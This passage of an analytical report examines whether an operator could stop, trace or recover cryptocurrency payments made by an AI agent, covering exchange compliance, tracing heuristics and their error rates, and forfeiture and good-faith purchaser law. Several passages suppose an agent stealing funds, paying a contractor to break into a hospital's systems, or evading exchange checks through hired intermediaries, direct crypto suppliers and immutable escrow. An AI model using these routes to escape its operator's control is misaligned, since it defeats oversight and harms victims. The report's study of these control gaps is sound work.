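Other exchanges had the same problem. ICIJ found that a Binance-hosted address had received $700,000, nearly all of it from accounts at Coinbase. The US Treasury attributes the address to a money launderer for the Sinaloa drug cartel. Coinbase said it had known about the transactions and that its contacts with the government led to sanctions on the address. A Russian launderer working for North Korea had an account at HTX, which didn't respond.

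On the day the investigation came out, Binance published figures saying that its direct exposure to illicit funds had fallen by at least 96 percent since early 2023, to 0.007 percent of transaction volume in June 2025. It based the calculation on Chainalysis data. ICIJ's *Tracing firms say Binance's clean-up claims left out key crime stats* reports that Chainalysis said it hadn't done the analysis and that Binance had omitted categories of crime, including funds stolen by hackers. TRM Labs said a second figure, 0.016 percent, also left out hacks. Binance replied that it had been open about the omissions and that the numbers still showed a large improvement.

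Both sides may be right about their own numbers, because a tiny share of Binance's business is still a lot of money. Binance handled about $18.4 trillion in trades in 2023, and 0.007 percent of that would be $1.3 billion. Counting only "direct" transfers also leaves out money that passes through an intermediate wallet. A similar dispute arose over Iran. In April 2026, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) questioned Binance's statement that only $110,000 had moved directly between it and four major Iranian exchanges in a year, given press reports of hundreds of millions of dollars reaching entities linked to Iran. Binance denied knowing of any money laundering.

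It is unclear whether fines and guilty pleas will change this. OKX's penalty was more than twice the amount its customers received from Huione in the period ICIJ examined, which ought to deter an exchange that expects to pay it. But in 2025 the US Justice Department said it would no longer pursue platforms for crimes their users commit, and that October President Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao.

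### Alerts shared between companies

An exchange may miss a suspicious deposit because nobody has told it about the address. TRM Labs launched Beacon Network on August 20, 2025, to solve this problem. TRM Labs (2025) lists Coinbase, Binance, PayPal, Kraken, OKX and HTX among the founding members.

TRM Labs' *What is Beacon Network?* describes a four-step process. A verified investigator at an exchange, police force or security firm flags an address. TRM's software then automatically follows the money as it moves to new addresses. If the money reaches a member company, that company gets an alert, reviews the risk and decides whether to hold the funds, ideally before the customer can withdraw them. TRM claims this cuts the time between detection and action from days to minutes.

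The published results are small so far, and all come from TRM, which sells the software. In one case, an alert helped an exchange hold $1.5 million from a global scam. In another, investigators located $800,000 that they expected to return to victims. TRM says Beacon "disrupted" $50 million in assets in 2025, a little over four months after the launch. TRM doesn't define "disrupted", which could include payments that a company rejected and the sender still controls. For comparison, the FBI estimates that Americans lost $9.3 billion to cryptocurrency crime in 2024.

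In November 2026, TRM added a service in which its staff trace stolen crypto and prepare requests for the police. TRM claims the service helped 14 agencies in ten countries stop more than $35 million in 15 cases (Jones, 2026, *TRM Labs Builds Rapid Response Layer for Stolen Crypto*). The average was about $2.3 million per case, so a police force with a $200,000 case may have to wait.

Redbord says members account for about 85 percent of trading on centralized exchanges, but someone who wants to cash out can use the exchanges that handle the rest. Members also aren't obliged to hold any funds. Binance and OKX are both members, and the Huione deposits show how much discretion an exchange has even over money from a notorious address.

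Only verified members can send Beacon alerts, so an operator that isn't one would have to persuade an exchange, the police or a security firm to flag the agent's payment. That should be easy if the agent stole the money. If the agent hired someone, flagging the contractor's address as criminal would be false and could cut an innocent person off from most large exchanges at once.

### Whether the recipient needs an exchange

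The argument for relying on exchanges is that few landlords or supermarkets take ether, so the recipient will eventually want ordinary money, and the company that exchanges it can ask for a name and hold the funds. The ICIJ investigation supports this argument better than its headlines suggest. Huione's customers had good reason to avoid supervised companies and still sent at least $634 million to two of them. ICIJ also interviewed 45 scam victims, and in most cases the money reached accounts at major exchanges. Criminals evidently find large exchanges useful enough to accept the risk of a hold, though that risk may have been low.

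Cash desks, which swap cryptocurrency for banknotes, are the clearest exception to identity checks. An ICIJ reporter who visited more than a dozen in Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates found that they rarely asked for identification. One in Kyiv paid him the full value of his USDT. Crystal Intelligence, a tracing firm, estimates that desks in Hong Kong alone processed at least $2.5 billion in 2024. Alona Katz, who leads a cryptocurrency unit for prosecutors in Brooklyn, said her team often traces victims' savings to such desks and can't trace them any further.

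Some people use cash desks lawfully, for example to send money to relatives. Governments have started to act against the desks, and Crystal Intelligence reports raids on eight sites in London and the loss of 47 licences in Canada after the reporting. ICIJ found that customers of Binance, Bybit and OKX send large sums to cash desks, and that one Kraken account sent $2.1 million to a desk in Armenia in July 2024. Exchanges could also do more, because they can refuse such a withdrawal if they know who owns the receiving address.

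Suppliers who accept cryptocurrency directly are a more ordinary exception, and probably a more important one for an AI agent. If a hosting company takes USDC for server time and pays its own suppliers in USDC, no exchange has to handle the money, though Circle could still freeze it. If the company takes ether and spends it as ether, neither an exchange nor an issuer can stop the payments. FATF reports that countries with partial bans often forbid paying with cryptocurrency but let people invest in it. Such a rule keeps the exchange necessary, but only 12 countries in the survey had a partial ban of any kind.

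Even a few alternatives to exchanges weaken the deterrent considerably. The contractor in the earlier example needs a better than 60 percent chance of being able to spend the payment. Suppose exchanges would hold half of all such payments, which is much more than the evidence suggests. A contractor who has to use an exchange would decline the job, because the chance of getting the money is only 50 percent. An even chance of being able to spend the money some other way raises the overall chance to 75 percent, which makes the job worth taking. The risk is even lower for a contractor who knows of a cheap alternative beforehand.

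Identity checks also fail when a real person opens an account for someone else. In a Minnesota case, a man lost more than $1 million to a fake investment platform, and a private investigator traced over half of it to accounts at Binance and other exchanges. Binance gave the police its customer files under subpoena. One account, in the name of a woman with an address in a Chinese village, had moved over $7 million in USDT within months. Another was registered to a 24-year-old in rural Myanmar and had moved $2 million in nine months, more than a thousand times the country's average annual salary. Erin West, a former prosecutor who reviewed the files for ICIJ, thought criminals had opened the accounts in other people's names or had made trafficking victims open them.

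The exchange had a name and an address for both accounts, but no information about where the money came from. Asking about its source might have exposed the accounts, because the sums were implausible for the people named. The same question would do much less against an agent that pays a person to receive money on its behalf. A freelance programmer with a $200,000 invoice looks normal, so to detect the agent, the exchange would have to find out who was giving the programmer instructions. An agent that can hire someone who passes an identity check honestly has less need to pass one itself.

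If the contractor really is independent, the checks work as intended and the payment still goes through. But the operator gains a person to pursue, because the exchange can tell a court who owns the account and which bank received any withdrawals, even after the account is empty.

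## How accurately payments can be traced

Before an exchange can hold a payment or name the customer who received it, an investigator has to connect the customer's deposit address to the agent. Investigators do this by blockchain tracing, in which they follow payments on the public ledger and link addresses to people or organizations. Anyone can check the payments, but the links are mostly inferences. A wrong link can lead a stablecoin issuer to freeze an uninvolved person's money. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns that wrong links can also lead to missed or false convictions.

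### How investigators get from an address to a name

A Bitcoin user typically has many addresses. Suppose a buyer holds 3 bitcoin at address A and 2 at address B, and wants to pay a seller 4. The buyer's wallet software combines both amounts in one transaction, which needs a signature from each address's private key. An investigator who sees this transaction infers that one person controls both addresses. If a later transaction spends from both B and a third address, C, the investigator groups all three into a cluster.

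This co-spend rule is the oldest and most widely used way of grouping addresses. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, Harrigan and Fretter (2016) concluded that it works so well mainly because people reuse addresses and their wallets combine addresses when they could avoid it. The rule fails when several people deliberately make one transaction together. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) cautions against applying it to such joint transactions, but an investigator first has to recognize them, and missing one can merge all of two strangers' addresses into a single cluster.

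Investigators also try to recognize change. The buyer's transaction spends all 5 bitcoin, so 4 go to the seller and 1 comes back to the buyer, usually at a new address. The ledger doesn't mark which amount is the change, so investigators guess and add the address they pick to the buyer's cluster. If they guess wrong, they add the seller's address. FinIntegrity describes a partial check, in which the investigator follows later payments until one transaction spends from both a supposed change address and an address from the start of the chain. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) reported that researchers then had no reliable records of which payments were change, so they couldn't measure how often these guesses were right.

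An Ethereum address works more like a bank account. It has a running balance and sends the exact amount, so investigators have no change or co-spending to link addresses by and instead follow transfers from one address to the next. For stablecoins, Juvinski and colleagues read the transfer events that the token contracts publish, because the raw transaction can name the wrong party. If wallet A submits a transaction that moves B's tokens to C, the transaction lists A as the initiator, but the event correctly shows a payment from B to C.

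In one traced trail, about 90 USDT left Tornado Cash and about 82 USDT reached Binance 26 minutes later, after passing through two other wallets. The blockchain events prove that each transfer happened, but not that the same person owned the wallets in between.

An address or cluster is unnamed until someone identifies it. Investigators get names from addresses that companies publish, small deposits they make to a service, and records that police seize. *Argumentation Schemes* calls a link to an exchange arguably the most important, because police can then ask the exchange for the customer's details.

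One label can name every address in a cluster, so a wrong label can misidentify them all. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) points out that one wrongly labelled starting address inflates the total for a whole criminal group. Chainalysis tries to avoid false matches by leaving an address unnamed when it can't tie that address to a single owner, according to *Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces* (2021). As a result, it misses more addresses.

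### Dividing stolen money from clean money

Even a perfect record of payments doesn't show where stolen money went once it has been mixed with clean money at one address. If an address receives 60 stolen units and then 40 clean ones, and pays out 50, nothing on the ledger determines which units left. Investigators therefore have to adopt a rule, and three are commonly used.

The all-tainted rule treats everything that mixes with stolen money as stolen, so all 50 units count as stolen. The proportional rule assigns the payment the same share of stolen money as the balance, which gives 50 × 60/100 = 30 stolen units. First-in-first-out treats money as leaving in the order it arrived. Since the first 60 units were stolen, all 50 count as stolen under this rule too.

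If the 40 clean units arrive first, first-in-first-out treats the payment as 40 clean units and 10 stolen ones. The other two rules give the same answers as before.

| Rule | 60 stolen arrive first: stolen units in the payment | Stolen units left behind | 40 clean arrive first: stolen units in the payment | Stolen units left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tainted | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Proportional | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
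| First-in-first-out | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

At $4,000 per unit, the example could describe an agent that held $240,000 from fraud and $160,000 of its operator's money, and paid a contractor $200,000. The stolen part of that payment is $200,000, $120,000 or $40,000, depending on the rule and the order of the deposits.

The all-tainted rule is simple and misses no stolen money, but it counts 100 units as stolen when only 60 were, and the total grows as the recipients pay other people. The proportional rule keeps the total at 60 but spreads it across more people in small shares. If the contractor adds the 50 units to 950 clean ones, the new balance is 3 percent stolen, and an exchange has to decide whether that is enough to put a hold on the account. First-in-first-out keeps the stolen money with fewer people, but the contractor's loss then depends on the order of two deposits the contractor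 had nothing to do with.

Courts face the same problem with ordinary bank accounts. In *United States v. Erker*, a fraud defendant had mixed criminal proceeds with other money, and the charge required a withdrawal of more than $10,000 in proceeds. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court found the government had proved such a withdrawal beyond a reasonable doubt. Tracing software can apply any of the three rules instantly, but it is a legal question which one is fair to the contractor.

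### Tests against known answers

To measure the accuracy of tracing, researchers need to know who owned the addresses. In *Ghost Clusters* (2025), Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg used records that police had seized from three criminal services: BestMixer, which mixed customers' coins, and two online black markets, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. They first interviewed front-line investigators about their use of tracing tools. They then compared Chainalysis' labels with the seized records, looking at which addresses overlapped, how much money flowed through them and what role each address played.

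In one study, Chainalysis correctly identified between 24.54 and 94.85 percent of the addresses belonging to a service, with fewer than 0.5 percent false positives. The researchers call its attributions a reliable lower bound, because an address that Chainalysis attributes to a service almost certainly belongs to it, but many others may be missing. Coverage also changed over time and depended heavily on whether Chainalysis had labelled certain key addresses. The researchers found it hard to generalize the results when they added a second tracing company.

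If Chainalysis's false positive rate of less than 0.5 percent applies to labelled addresses, any one label is unlikely to be wrong, but up to 50 in every 10,000 addresses belong to somebody other than the named owner. The high miss rate matters more to an operator trying to stop an agent's payment, because an exchange that relies on the labels may let the money through.

Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, got a much worse result for the co-spend rule on its own. They compared its clusters with lists of addresses that European cryptocurrency companies were legally required to report. The rule did well when judged only on the reported addresses. It never merged two of the companies, and it joined 71 percent of the address pairs that belonged to the same company, though one large company accounted for much of this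 success. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value* cites a similar average of 69 percent from an earlier test.

The rule did much worse when Müller and colleagues judged whole clusters, including addresses that no company had reported. Its precision, the share of its matches that were right, was 0.36. Its recall, the share of true matches that it found, was 0.44. For some companies the rule failed almost completely. The precision figure could be too low if the companies' lists were incomplete, since some of the unreported addresses might have been theirs.

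These results are compatible with the low false-positive rate in *Ghost Clusters*. Müller and colleagues tested the co-spend rule alone on lawful companies, whereas Lubbertsen and colleagues tested Chainalysis' commercial product, which combines several methods and holds back doubtful matches. The comparison suggests that these additions matter a great deal, and that an investigator who uses only the co-spend rule shouldn't assume Chainalysis' error rate.

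The seized-service test may overstate the accuracy of Chainalysis' tools, however. MEXC's *Hazy Transparency* (2026), an article reposted from the news site Blockhead, argues that police had seized all three services long before the test, so tracing firms already knew about them and could have built their tools around them. The writers had contributed to a court brief against Chainalysis' tools, so they are not neutral, but their objection is reasonable, and a better test would use a service that nobody has seized yet.

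For their own test, they converted the records of ten Tornado Cash pools into an equivalent set of Bitcoin-style joint transactions and applied the co-spend rule. In every pool, the false-positive rate was at least 7 percent and the miss rate was at least 18 percent. Both rates were above 50 percent in four of the pools.

This is weak evidence about Chainalysis, because the test, which the paper calls "particularly brutal", deliberately used transactions known to violate the co-spend rule's assumption. A competent investigator wouldn't apply the rule to a transaction known to be joint. But the test shows how badly the rule can fail when an investigator doesn't realize what kind of service is behind the addresses. To catch such failures, *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) trains a model on the wider pattern of transactions and uses it to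 pick out suspicious merges within a cluster.

The accuracy an issuer needs depends on what it plans to do. A match that is right 36 percent of the time would exceed the 2.4 percent threshold calculated earlier for a short freeze, but not the 43 percent threshold for a freeze that ruins a business. Weak tracing evidence can therefore justify stopping money for a few days while someone checks the evidence.

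### StableAML: learning from existing labels

Investigators can also look for suspicious wallets by how they behave. In February 2026, Juvinski and colleagues released StableAML, a data set for training software to recognize wallets involved in money laundering. They selected 16,433 labeled wallets from all 334,754,008 transfers of USDT and USDC on Ethereum between November 2017 and August 2025. About 49 percent of the wallets were normal, 37 percent belonged to hackers and scammers, and 15 percent were on an issuer's or government's blocklist.

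They described each wallet with 68 features in four groups:

- dealings with services such as exchanges, swap platforms and lending platforms
- indirect links, such as payments to or from someone who had dealt with a flagged wallet
- the size of transfers, including whether they exceeded $1,000, $5,000 or $10,000
- timing and fixed properties, such as bursts of activity and whether the address was a contract

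Some of these patterns are easy to spot by eye. In one example, a wallet received four payments of exactly 50,000 USDT from the same sender within 16 minutes.

Juvinski and colleagues trained several models on 80 percent of the wallets and tested them on the rest. They scored each model by macro-F1, the unweighted average of its F1 scores for the three classes of wallet, so that a model could not score well just by getting the largest class right. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). For example, precision of 0.9 and recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.72.

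Tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees, scored significantly higher than graph neural networks, which pass information between wallets along their payments. The difference may be due more to the setup than to the methods. The graph included only the labelled wallets from a network of nearly 55 million, so most of each wallet's trading partners were missing. Juvinski and colleagues left them out on purpose to imitate a future in which investigators can see only part of the network, and they caution against treating the result as a general ranking.

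The labels are a larger problem. Juvinski and colleagues took the blocklisted class partly from the issuers' own freeze events, so a model that predicts this class well has learned to predict whom Tether and Circle freeze. Its accuracy doesn't show that those freezes were correct, and most of the freezes Wu and colleagues studied have no public explanation. The "normal" wallets are those that Chainalysis, TRM Labs and Crystal Intelligence hadn't flagged. Juvinski and colleagues acknowledge that the number of criminal wallets these firms miss is unknown, and that some of the model features come from the same intelligence as the labels.

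The researchers also excluded wallets from the normal class if they were within two or three payments of a known criminal wallet. This keeps out hidden accomplices, but it also removes innocent people who happened to trade with a criminal's customer. The data therefore left out the hardest cases. A feature that measures closeness to flagged wallets will look powerful when the normal wallets close to them have already been removed.

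The sample also makes the task look easier because criminal and blocklisted wallets make up about half of it, but only 0.66 percent of the full network. A hypothetical classifier that catches 95 percent of bad wallets and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones would be right in about 95 percent of its alerts on the sample. On the full network, it would flag about 346,000 bad wallets and 2.7 million good ones, so only 11 percent of its alerts would be right.

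That might still be an improvement for a compliance team. Juvinski and colleagues cite a false-positive rate above 95 percent for conventional rule-based systems, presumably meaning the share of alerts that are false. They propose using their models to decide which wallets staff should examine first, and state that proving money laundering takes evidence from outside the blockchain. An issuer that automatically froze wallets based on such a score would mostly freeze those of innocent people.

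### The dispute over Bitcoin Fog

Courts have had to decide whether tracing is reliable enough to put before a jury. In *United States v. Sterlingov*, prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' bitcoin. According to L33tz and Baydakova, the government said close to $336 million passed through the service, including $78 million linked to online black markets. Prosecutors relied partly on Reactor, Chainalysis' tracing software.

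The defence wanted the court to exclude this evidence because nobody had established how often Chainalysis's software was wrong. Fortune (2024) reports that the defence called an expert from CipherTrace, a competing tracing firm owned by Mastercard. That rivalry doesn't invalidate the objection, because without an error rate a jury can't tell whether the software's matches are right 60 percent of the time or 99 percent.

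American judges assess expert evidence under Rule 702 and the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision. They consider a method's known or potential error rate along with factors such as testing and peer review, and no single factor is decisive. Schwinger's *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* explains that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the standard. The rule's drafters reworded it in December 2023, partly because they thought many courts had been applying it incorrectly.

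After hearings in the summer of 2023, the trial court admitted the Reactor testimony on February 29, 2024 (Money Laundering News, *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial*, 2024). FinIntegrity quotes the court as calling the blockchain an "overwhelming mass" of data that no jury could interpret unaided. This is a good reason to let experts use software, but the error rate is still missing.

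The jury convicted Sterlingov on all counts in March 2024, and the court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. His lawyers appealed, calling the forensic evidence circumstantial and arguing that prosecutors had not tied him to a crime in Washington (Keely, 2025, *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence*). The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case in May 2026 and later upheld the conviction. It found the forensic evidence linking him to Bitcoin Fog sufficiently reliable (Law360, *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*).

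These rulings make it easier for prosecutors to use tracing evidence in later cases, but they don't measure its accuracy. *Ghost Clusters*, which came out 18 months after the trial court's order, supplies some of the numbers the defence had asked for. The low false-positive rate it reports supports the court's decision, since one of the three services it tested was a mixer, like Bitcoin Fog. But it didn't test Bitcoin Fog, and its results varied too much between services to assume they apply there.

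### Where the trail becomes uncertain

Investigators lose certainty when many people's money passes through one place, such as an exchange's shared wallet or a mixing service. They also lose certainty when someone swaps one asset for another or moves money to another blockchain, because they then have to match what went in with what came out. *A Survey of Transaction Tracing Techniques for Blockchain Systems* (2025) notes the recent spread of exchange services that never take custody of their users' money. If such a service has no customer records, a court order can't get investigators the missing information from it.

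Uncertainty also grows with the length of a trail. If each link has a 95 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a trail of five links has a 77 percent chance of being entirely right and a trail of ten links has a 60 percent chance. Some trails become uncertain faster than others, and investigators lost track of a larger share of the Bybit money than of the Binance money.

Tracing sometimes leads to an address whose owner hasn't been identified. BlockSec's *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) acknowledges that the firm can't always classify money sent to such an address. Labels improve with time. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the firm's estimate of illicit payments in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year, largely because the firm had identified more criminal organizations. An exchange that checked a deposit in 2023 might therefore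 have found nothing wrong with an address that Chainalysis would flag in 2024. The new label can still help an investigator, but the customer may have withdrawn the money by then.

### Finding money, naming its holder and stopping it

An operator trying to stop an agent's payments can use the agent's logs and keys to see which addresses it paid. Unlike most investigators, the operator therefore doesn't need clustering to find the first recipient. Tracing errors begin when that recipient moves the money on.

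An operator who finds the money may still not know who controls it, and neither fact is enough to stop the money from moving. Anyone can locate the agent's ether, but nobody can freeze it. Tether can freeze the contractor's USDT without knowing the contractor's name.

The name on an exchange account doesn't prove who controls it, because somebody else may be using the account. A cluster of addresses shows, at best, that whoever spent the money had several keys. The spender could be one person, a company's staff or a piece of software.

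The ledger doesn't show what a payment was for. A $200,000 payment for harmless programming looks the same as one for breaking into a hospital's computers. Investigators can sometimes infer the purpose from the recipient, for instance if the money goes to a known black market, but an ordinary contractor's address doesn't indicate what the work was.

The ledger does not show whether an AI agent took part in a payment. A valid signature proves that someone or something used the key, and an agent's signature looks like a person's. Payments made at all hours and at regular intervals might suggest an agent, but ordinary payroll programs and trading bots also pay this way. StableAML treats repeated identical payments as a possible sign of laundering, so an agent that legitimately pays 50 suppliers the same fee every hour could look more suspicious than one that makes a single harmful payment. Investigators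 would need the operator's logs, the agent's instructions or the recipient's messages to establish that an agent made a payment, and why.

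## Court orders, forfeiture and wrongful freezes

An issuer or an exchange can decide on its own to freeze money. Returning the money usually takes a legal claim, because a company that paid it to the wrong person could have to pay again. In American fraud cases the usual route is forfeiture, in which a court transfers property connected with a crime to the government, which can then pay the victims.

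### From a freeze to a payment

In the summer of 2023, someone calling herself Anna Wang befriended a man on Facebook and persuaded him to invest through a fake cryptocurrency platform. The FBI traced his money, which had been mixed with other victims', to five addresses holding 927,155.442 USDT. The court opinion, *United States v. Approximately 927,155.442 Usdt* (Law.co, 2026), gives the dates.

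| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Tether freezes the five addresses at the request of law enforcement |
| November 13, 2025 | The government files a forfeiture complaint in Washington |
| Early 2026 | The government posts a public notice for at least 30 days, and nobody files a claim |
| May 2026 | The court clerk records a default |
| August 7, 2026 | The government asks for an urgent ruling because a victim is about to lose their home |
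| August 21, 2026 | Judge Christopher Cooper orders forfeiture |

The order came 32 months after the freeze and covered less than 7 percent of the more than $14 million that the scheme took from over a dozen victims. The government said it intended to compensate the homeowner but couldn't until it owned the tokens.

In a Maine case, the FBI seized 470,773 USDT traced to two people who had lost more than $800,000 in 2022, and a court ordered its forfeiture. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the payment in March 2026 in *Department of Justice to Return $470,735 to Victims of Cryptocurrency Investment Scheme*. The victims got back less than 59 percent of their money, about four years after losing it.

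Between the freeze and the complaint, prosecutors often obtain a seizure warrant, a judge's order to take the property into government custody. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint in Forfeiture* (2025) describes this stage in an Ohio fraud case. Tether froze three addresses on June 21 and 25, 2024, and a magistrate judge issued the warrant on August 21. Tether then burned the tokens and, around November 20, reissued 8,207,578 USDT to a government wallet. Prosecutors filed the forfeiture complaint on February 27, 2025.

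BlockSec had said that a burn requires a forfeiture order or a victim's petition, but in the Ohio case a seizure warrant was enough. The issuer reissued the tokens into government custody five months after the freeze, before any court had decided who should own them.

Tether is a foreign company, which would normally complicate a U.S. forfeiture. In *United States v. 4,992,845.06 USDT Virtual Currency* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025), a North Carolina case over nearly $5 million, an FBI agent's declaration refers to a "Tether-specific exemption" from the treaty process by which one country asks another for legal help. An issuer that insisted on that process would probably take longer to hand over tokens.

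### When the money is the defendant

These lawsuits name the property as the defendant, a procedure called *in rem* ("against the thing"). In the Washington case, the clerk issued an arrest warrant for the USDT. Anyone who wants to keep the money must file a claim, and if nobody does, the government can win by default.

A case against the property could be useful when the payer is an AI agent. The agent has no legal personality, so prosecutors can't charge it and it can't file a claim. The court can proceed without putting the payer on trial, as long as it has authority over the money and someone is able to hand it over.

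The theft from SafeMoon, a cryptocurrency company, comes close to this situation. On March 28, 2023, someone tried to exploit a flaw in SafeMoon's trading pool. An automated trading bot detected the transaction and made the profitable trade first, taking more than $8.5 million. The bot's operator threatened to keep all the money unless SafeMoon gave up a share, and SafeMoon gave up 20 percent. The FBI seized about half of that share from accounts at the exchange OKX 48 days after the theft.

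Investigators never identified the original attacker or the bot's operator. The government still cleared title to more than $680,000 and began returning it to the trustee handling SafeMoon's bankruptcy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States returns over $680,000 in stolen cryptocurrency using civil asset forfeiture*.

An agent that somebody has deliberately shut down usually has a known operator. Suing the property matters more when the operator is unknown, abroad or unwilling to admit owning the agent. The government must still try to notify possible owners. In North Carolina, prosecutors addressed a letter to "Owner of Cryptocurrency Wallet", listed nine addresses and gave the recipient 35 days to file a claim. If only an agent held the key to such an address, the letter might go unanswered.

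The procedure also doesn't give anyone technical control over the money. OKX could hand over what was in its accounts. A judge could issue a warrant for the $200,000 of ether in the agent's second escrow contract, but nobody could carry it out until the contract paid someone.

### What the government still has to prove

A judge may issue a seizure warrant on probable cause, which is less than proof. The later forfeiture complaint must contain enough detail to support a reasonable belief that the government can win at trial. If someone contests the case, the government must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the property is forfeitable, which in the cases described here means connecting it to fraud or money laundering.

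A default involves much less scrutiny. Cooper treated the government's factual allegations as admitted and, borrowing from an earlier case, called the test for the complaint a "low bar". A few people had told Tether they owned some of the frozen USDT, but they broke off contact when the FBI asked who they were. That is suspicious, but it also meant nobody challenged the FBI's tracing in court. Forfeitures by default are therefore weak evidence of how accurate tracing is.

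Prosecutors who sue the property itself don't need a human defendant, but they still need a crime. Wire fraud, for example, requires someone to have devised or intended a scheme to defraud. If an agent deceives people and no person intended it to, it is unsettled whether prosecutors could prove wire fraud.

The grounds for freezing or seizing a lawful payment are even weaker. If the operator authorized the agent to pay the contractor $200,000 for ordinary programming, and the contractor did the work, the money isn't the proceeds of a crime.

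An Ohio case over the same amount, by contrast, began with a theft, which gave the government grounds to seek forfeiture. In February 2024, someone moved bitcoin worth about $340,000 out of a victim's wallet without authorization. Investigators traced part of it to 200,000 USDT, which Tether froze in March. A judge issued a warrant on July 31, and prosecutors filed for forfeiture on October 3, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seeks to Forfeit 200,000 Tether (“USDT”) Cryptocurrency, Valued at $200,000*.

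If a lawful payment leads to a dispute, such as over undelivered work or an accidental overpayment, the operator's remedy is a private lawsuit. The operator would have to identify the contractor and find a court with authority over them. If the contractor had instead been paid to break into a hospital's computers, prosecutors could probably seek the fee as proceeds of that crime.

When money laundering is involved, forfeiture can reach money that nobody stole. In the $8.2 million Ohio case, prosecutors argue that laundering a mixed sum makes the whole transfer forfeitable, including the clean part, and that clean money already at an address is forfeitable if it helps hide stolen money arriving there. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ohio Woman Loses Life Savings in Cryptocurrency Investment Scam* puts the losses of the 33 identified victims at about $4.9 million, some $3.3 million less than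 the amount seized.

On this theory, the choice between the three rules for dividing mixed money would matter much less. If an agent laundered $240,000 of fraud proceeds together with $160,000 of clean money, prosecutors could seek all $400,000. But they would have to prove laundering, and paying a supplier from a mixed balance doesn't by itself show that anyone meant to conceal where the money came from.

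### Recipients who acted in good faith

Suppose the agent did steal the $200,000 and then paid it to a contractor who knew nothing about the theft. The victim and the contractor are both innocent, but only one of them can have the money.

Federal forfeiture law has an innocent-owner defence. Someone who acquired property after the crime can keep it by proving that they gave value in good faith and neither knew nor had reasonable cause to believe that the property was forfeitable. The statute expressly includes people who sell services, so it covers a contractor who was paid for work. To meet the burden of proof, the contractor would have to identify themselves and, ideally, produce invoices.

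Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial law, deals with competing private claims. Most US states have adopted the article since its publication in 2022. It covers "controllable electronic records", meaning digital assets whose holder can use them, exclude others from using them and transfer those powers. Bitcoin fits this description, and stablecoins probably do too.

Under Article 12, a "qualifying purchaser" is someone who obtains control of such a record for value, in good faith and without notice of anyone else's property claim to it. That person takes the record free of those claims. A contractor who had finished the work before hearing of the theft would normally qualify. The victim could still sue the thief but couldn't reclaim the tokens from the contractor.

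A supplier's promise to do work for an agent counts as value only to the extent that the supplier has performed it, so a contractor paid in advance is more exposed before starting than after finishing. A contractor who knew that the FBI had listed the agent's address as holding stolen funds would have trouble claiming lack of notice. Someone who received the money as a gift gave no value and gets no protection.

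The contractor also doesn't lose out just because the payer was a program. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, recognizes contracts made by electronic agents even when no person reviewed the agents' actions.

These rules exist because trade would be slow and costly if every supplier had to investigate the history of every payment. They also mean that much of what an agent spends cannot be recovered. If an agent hires honest people and pays them after they deliver, its operator and even its victims have little claim to the money.

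An owner with good title still can't move frozen tokens, however. Article 12 settles who owns the asset, but Tether keeps the technical power to freeze it, and state commercial law can't override federal forfeiture. A contractor could legally own $200,000 in USDT and still have to sue Tether to spend it.

### Van Loon and contracts nobody controls

The government can also use sanctions, which prohibit people from dealing with a listed person's property. In August 2022, OFAC listed the mixing service Tornado Cash, including 37 of its smart contracts. At least 20 of these were immutable, so nobody could change or remove them. The developers had given up control of the service's pools in 2020, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants.

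Six users of Tornado Cash who had lawful reasons for wanting privacy sued. One had used the service to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. The relevant emergency-powers law lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The parties disputed whether a program that nobody controls is property.

On November 26, 2024, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled that OFAC had exceeded its authority by sanctioning Tornado Cash's immutable smart contracts. Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. TREA*, wrote for the court that the contracts were not the property of a foreign national or entity. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), a law firm's analysis, explains that they were not property because nobody could own them, control them or exclude others from them. The appeals judges rejected the trial court's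 comparison of the contracts to vending machines because a vending machine has an owner.

On March 18, 2025, the U.S. Department of the Treasury asked the trial court to limit the judgment to the immutable contracts, arguing that the appeals court hadn't settled the status of the changeable ones or of Tornado Cash as an organization, according to the DeFi Education Fund, which lobbies for decentralized finance. Three days later, the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list entirely, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the court.

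The ruling concerned the contracts' code. It doesn't mean that money inside an immutable contract belongs to no one, and it doesn't protect people from legal action. Willett noted that US prosecutors had charged two of the developers and that Dutch authorities had arrested a third. Courts in other parts of the US don't have to follow the decision, and Congress could change the statute.

For the agent's ether, the decision means OFAC probably couldn't list the escrow contract itself as property. That may matter little, because a listing wouldn't have stopped the code from running. It would mainly have deterred people from using the contract and given companies such as Circle a legal reason to freeze their own tokens held there.

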